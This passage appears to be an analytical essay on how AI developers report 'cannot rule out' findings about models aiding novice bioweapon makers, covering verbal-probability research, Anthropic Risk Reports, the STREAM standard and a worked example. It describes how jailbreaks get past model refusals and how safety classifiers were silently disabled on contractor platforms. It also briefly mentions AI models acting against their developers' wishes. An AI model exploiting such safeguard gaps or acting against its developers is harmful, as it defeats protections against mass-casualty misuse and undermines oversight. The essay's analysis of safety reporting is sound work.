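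The IPCC's definitions helped little when readers had to look them up. Of the volunteers who could consult them, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the defined one, compared with 51% of those given no guidance.

A larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), found the same pattern outside America. In 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages, people generally took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

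"Cannot rule out" may produce a similar error. Readers might put the chance that a model has the capability at about a third when the assessor thinks it is 3%, and they might underestimate it when the assessor thinks it is 90%. Readers may also disagree about the event itself. Budescu and colleagues pointed out that people who differ over "a large abrupt transition" in ocean currents may disagree about "large" as well as about its probability. Readers may likewise disagree about what Anthropic means by "significant" help.

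A developer that thought the capability improbable could write "unlikely" instead of "cannot rule out", but that word has drawbacks too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, in which people thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome described as "unlikely" than behind one given "a small probability". According to Teigen, people also tend to disregard outcomes described as unlikely, which would be a problem if the outcome were a pandemic.

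#### The phrase itself

Researchers have paid little attention to the phrase "it cannot be ruled out" itself. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) mentions it, along with "risk remains", among expressions that are "too indeterminate to be useful". That verdict comes from Barnes's *Making Intelligence Analysis More Intelligent* (2016), which describes a Canadian intelligence unit's trial of numerical probabilities. No experiment appears to have measured what probability ordinary readers attach to the phrase, so the comparison with the IPCC's terms is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

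Teigen's review also suggests why readers might take "cannot rule out" to mean a higher risk than a company intends. Doctors sometimes say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement. Readers who suspect a company of softening bad news about its own product may likewise assume that the risk is higher than stated.

Hearing from two companies may increase the effect. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) finds that when people combine two similar verbal forecasts of the same event, the forecasts reinforce each other. Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent within two months of each other, and a reader could easily have taken the second as confirmation of the first. It was only partial confirmation, because the findings concerned different models and both companies relied on some of the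 same tests, including SecureBio's virology questions.

### Who is responsible for a misreading

Readers who take a "cannot rule out" finding as a warning, and journalists who report it as one, can make a good case that they have understood it. Companies do not publish every possibility they have failed to exclude, so mentioning one implies that it deserves attention, as Dougherty and Rysiew argued about conversation in general. Kent wanted officials to respond to a bare "possible" by making plans. Anthropic and OpenAI also applied burdensome safeguards, which gave readers another reason to think the companies were worried.

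Defenders of the developers reply that the documents state their limits plainly. OpenAI put its denial in the system card's short introduction, in the same sentence that Semafor quoted from. Anthropic wrote more than once that it had not determined that Opus 4 passed the threshold, and Kaplan repeated this to TIME. It is hard to see how either company could have made its denial much more prominent.

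Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different errors. A reader may reasonably infer that the possibility deserves attention, but not that it is probable, because even a remote chance of a pandemic would deserve attention. Journalists are mainly responsible when they omit a denial or report that a model "meets" a threshold when its developer only treated the model as meeting it. They could have avoided these errors by reading the summary, and TIME showed that a headline can be accurate by reporting just the safeguards.

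Developers bear more responsibility for errors about likelihood. They published no probability, so readers had to guess one, and psychologists had known for decades that such guesses vary widely. The IPCC experiment also weakens the argument that a clear explanation somewhere in the document is enough. Volunteers who could see the definitions with one click still misread "very unlikely" about as often as people who had no definitions, and readers of a news report would need much more effort to find the explanation in a system card.

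### Whether developers gain from sounding dangerous

Some sceptics suspect that developers welcome the alarm. A model that might help a novice make a weapon sounds impressively capable, and a company that announces the danger itself appears responsible. Pastor's article lends this suspicion some support. Its headline is frightening, but it praises Anthropic as one of the most "involved and transparent" companies on model safety and compares it favourably with OpenAI.

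The main reply to the charge that companies make these findings for publicity is that the findings put them at a disadvantage. Perrigo noted that safeguards that hinder legitimate users make a model less helpful than its rivals. Anthropic also cleared Sonnet 4 on the same day it reported one such finding, although a second would have brought more publicity. Epoch AI suspected that companies have the opposite incentive, to test lightly.

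This reply is weaker for warnings that trigger no immediate safeguards. When OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that some future models would reach the High level, it promised more testing but did not have to restrict any product. The prediction may have been sincere, and the company did apply High safeguards the next month, but the warning required much less of the company than the later finding did.

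The danger could be real even if the companies had a motive to exaggerate it. A better check is whether they published evidence that made their models look less dangerous. Both did, by reporting serious errors that specialists had found in their models' advice. None of the four articles from 2025 mentions these errors.

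## Reporting formats that separate evidence, default and action

When a developer says only that it "cannot rule out" a risk, readers have to guess what its tests found, what it concludes by default when tests are inconclusive, and what it did as a result. The headlines about bioterror show how easily those guesses go wrong. Developers and outside researchers have tried several fuller formats, and a fair test of each is whether a reader can identify the evidence, the default and the action.

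### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In a system card, Anthropic mostly describes what one model can do. In a Risk Report, which its rewritten policy requires every few months, Anthropic covers all its models together. For each kind of catastrophe, it describes the threat, the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, in that order.

Anthropic began its February argument about known chemical and biological weapons by stating that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the novice threshold, which left the question open. It also conceded that training a model to refuse would not stop an attacker, because widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most AI models. The case for low risk therefore depended heavily on the classifiers.

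Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A useful jailbreak would have to work on nearly every question without making the answers much worse. Anthropic had earlier predicted that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it had learned of no public ones since May 2025, although it paid hackers up to $45,000 for new ones and more than 100 took part each month. It considered other routes, such as stealing the model's weights or an exempt customer's credentials, less likely. It concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible".

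Readers can disagree with one step of this argument without rejecting the rest. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks a single conversation could be enough for an attacker stuck on one problem. Anthropic admitted that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short conversations gave significant help, and that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately.

For novel weapons, Anthropic relied instead on the limits of the model. It had not extended its classifiers to cover all the relevant uses, partly because doing so could obstruct valuable research. In one trial, experts who used Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus made an average of 5.6 critical errors, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the capability. Results on six computational biology tasks were less reassuring, as the model passed the lower threshold on all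 six and the upper one on three. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with "substantial uncertainty". This was the higher of its two ratings, even though it thought its models lacked the ability this threat required. The ratings make sense only because they also reflect safeguards and the quality of the evidence.

### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic did not define either label or give a range of probabilities in its February sections on these weapons. It did say that the ratings covered both the risk its models added to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition after reading the August report.

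The labels cover more than one kind of danger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used "very low, but not fully negligible" for the risk of AI models acting against their developers' wishes. Readers cannot tell from the label whether that risk was as large as the risk from known weapons.

Anthropic's August probabilities for novel weapons do not define the labels either. Mowshowitz objected that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. If "low" did extend to the highest of these probabilities, 1 in 50 per decade, it would include very large expected losses. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a 2% chance per decade of losing that much is an expected loss of $32 billion a year.

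The labels also mix probability with confidence. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty. For novel weapons, it had stated its uncertainty in a separate phrase. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk is greater or is less sure that the risk is small.

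### Why the rating for known weapons rose

Anthropic also raised its rating for known weapons to "low" in August and applied the new rating retroactively to February. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four ratings went up, neither above "low". Known and novel weapons now had the same rating, though Webull's summary mentions substantial uncertainty only for novel ones.

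The February rating changed because Anthropic learned that its classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms. The models themselves had not changed. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so finding the affected conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even a novice attacker.

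In February, Anthropic had anticipated that the classifiers might fail for periods. It judged such failures worse than a public jailbreak but expected them to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to three platforms to check that each blocked the same content, but it had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk.

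Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more concerned about "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". So the rating rose because Anthropic trusted its own safeguards less, not because it had found an attack or a more capable model.

A CB-1 verdict would not have shown this, because such a verdict concerns the model without safeguards. The longer format let readers see which part of the argument had failed, but it did not prevent the failure. The first rating was wrong by Anthropic's later standard.

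### A "very low" rating with too little evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed the February report's section on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its criticism does not cover them, but it shows how a developer can attach a confident label to weak evidence.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have picked the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

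Five people initially gave other answers. After contacting them again, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge this accurately, because its own research had found that developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

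METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without any report that the model had automated a key field of research. The rating was therefore probably right, but readers could not have known that from the evidence Anthropic gave. METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

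### The STREAM standard

Readers can catch an unsupported label only if the developer publishes enough detail. The 2025 forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complained that companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard to address this problem, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

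STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting question sets and similar automated tests in chemistry and biology. Many cover basic details, such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the margin of error and the scores of human experts. Several apply directly to "cannot rule out" findings. Under these, a developer should state which results would rule a capability in or out. It should also state what evidence would falsify its overall conclusion, whether it wrote those conditions down before testing, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

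Some of these details could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides test information into what developers should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give sensitive details to an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

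In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard, though they sent their scores to the companies for comment. They chose these reports, which predate the standard, because they were among the most detailed available.

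| Report | Most criteria met for any one test, at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

*The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test.*

The companies could have improved their reports by copying each other, since 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the three. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no expert baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert baseline but no confidence intervals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on Opus 4, but Anthropic did not meet even half of the criteria for any single test.

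Missing details about a test can change how readers interpret its results. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

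None of the reports gave conditions that would falsify its conclusions, which is the most serious omission for a "cannot rule out" finding. Anthropic had set pass marks for individual tests of Opus 4, but readers could not tell what combination of results would have led it to lift the "provisional" safeguards.

STREAM does not cover uplift trials or interviews by experts, which are often the most informative evidence. It also assesses the quality of the reporting rather than of the tests, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a saturated test. SecureBio reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on 322 virology questions, refused none of them, and outscored every expert who had taken the test. That describes the evidence clearly but does not settle whether OpenAI should apply safeguards, which depends on the default and on the safeguards' cost.

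### Warning levels below a threshold

Critics have proposed intermediate warning levels, which could also help readers by showing changes that "cannot rule out" hides. Anthropic expressed much the same doubt about three models in 2026, and a scale with more steps might have distinguished between them.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger "less demanding versions" of the full measures. It suggested this only for automated AI research, not for biological weapons, although some of its biology tests already have a lower and an upper mark.

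For novice uplift, the levels could follow the results of a trial. A model that passes the rule-out tests would reach the lowest level, and the developer would start a trial and prepare its classifiers. If the trial could not exclude an uplift above the margin, the developer would turn the classifiers on. If it showed an uplift above the margin, the developer would also restrict access to vetted users. Readers could tell from the level what the developer had found and what it was doing about it.

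The levels would inform readers only if developers kept to them. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly risky but has not crossed a threshold. More levels would create more occasions for both responses. Developers would also need new tests whenever models saturated the old ones, or every new model would go straight to the same level and stay there.

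### Publishing a probability range

A developer could publish how likely it thinks the capability is, without setting a threshold. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) offers a simple format. For a question about natural pandemics, it listed six forecasters' probabilities, from 10% to 30%, and combined them into an estimate of 22%. It put the historical record beside these, counting four such pandemics in the past 100 years. Readers can see that one forecaster was much less worried than the rest, and can compare all six estimates with the historical record.

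A common objection to publishing a single number is that a figure such as "22%" might look like a measurement. A range shows the uncertainty more honestly but can be too wide to be useful. For example, the highest of Anthropic's August estimates for novel weapons was 400 times the lowest.

Even a wide range can be precise enough for a decision, though. If safeguards are worth their cost at any probability above 0.4%, as in the earlier example of the $20 million precaution, an estimate of "5% to 60%" is enough to justify them. The width matters only when the range includes the action threshold, and in that case readers should know the decision was close.

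Experts also disagree, which an average can hide, but a list of individual estimates shows more of the disagreement than a label does. More seriously, METR doubts that people can answer such questions accurately. Publishing each estimate with its reasons would at least let outsiders check the forecasters later, as long as the questions are eventually answered. The question "Would this model significantly help a novice?" may never be answered, so developers would do better to ask forecasters to predict the result of a planned trial.

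Companies may worry most about legal and political exposure. If a developer published a 15% chance and released the model anyway, critics could quote that number after an attack. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, used a company's disclosures in a similar way in a letter to Anthropic, though the letter concerned hacking incidents and not biology. The office called what Anthropic had disclosed "troubling on its own terms" and quoted the company's description of its model's reasoning as grounds for further questions.

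This is a real disadvantage, and it falls on the companies that disclose most. But a developer that writes "we cannot rule out" has already put on record that it knew of the danger. A number would add to its exposure mainly if it had taken no precautions, or weaker ones than the number warranted, and that is when the public would most want to know.

| Format | Evidence | Default | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
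| Bare "cannot rule out" sentence | Missing | Missing | Missing, unless announced alongside |
| Risk Report | Mostly given, with some redactions | Given, as a duty to argue that the risk is low | Given in detail |
| STREAM | Given for automated tests only | Partly given, through results that would rule a capability in or out | Missing |
| Warning levels | Only the level reached | Given, if set in advance | Given, if each level has its own safeguards |
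| Probability range | Missing, unless reasons are attached | Not needed for the estimate | Missing |

### One finding rewritten

Suppose that an invented company, Northlake, has written of its new model: "Northlake cannot rule out that Heron would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon." A fuller version, combining the formats above, might read:

> Northlake's tests neither showed nor ruled out that Heron, without its safeguards, would significantly help novices make known biological weapons. Northlake has released Heron with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Nobody can safely test the real process, so Northlake used a harmless laboratory task. It decided before the trial that an increase in novices' success of more than 10 percentage points, compared with the tools of 2023, would count as significant. Without Heron, 40 of 200 science graduates (20%) completed the task. With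 Heron, 54 of 200 (27%) did. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of -1 to +15. Heron also beat the expert average on a set of virology questions, but so did Northlake's last three models, so Northlake gave that result little weight. Northlake applies the stronger safeguards unless the whole interval is below 10 points. Six assessors, working separately, put the chance that Heron would give significant help with the real process at 8%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 60%. Northlake considers the safeguards justified at any chance above 1%. It will lift them if a larger trial, using the best tools then available, puts the whole interval below 10 points. It will report the capability as shown if the whole interval is above 10 points.

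Readers who disagree with Northlake can use the same text. Someone who thinks a developer should have to prove danger can see that the interval includes zero and that the trial did not show uplift. A government that would act only on a probability above 50% can see that one assessor in six gave an estimate that high. The assessors' disagreement did not affect Northlake's decision, because even the lowest estimate was well above 1%.

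A trial that could reverse the finding would be demanding but feasible. With 800 people in each group and the same success rate without the model, an observed difference of less than about six percentage points would rule out the capability, and one of more than about 14 points would show that Heron has it. The trial would cost about $20 million, based on the cost per person of the eight-week laboratory trial.

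The opening paragraph has to make sense alone because a journalist may use nothing else, so it includes both denials and the precaution. The numbers appear beside the claims they support because the climate studies found that few readers benefit from definitions they have to look up.

Northlake's choice of 10 points is still a judgment, and so is its assumption that the harmless task resembles the real one.
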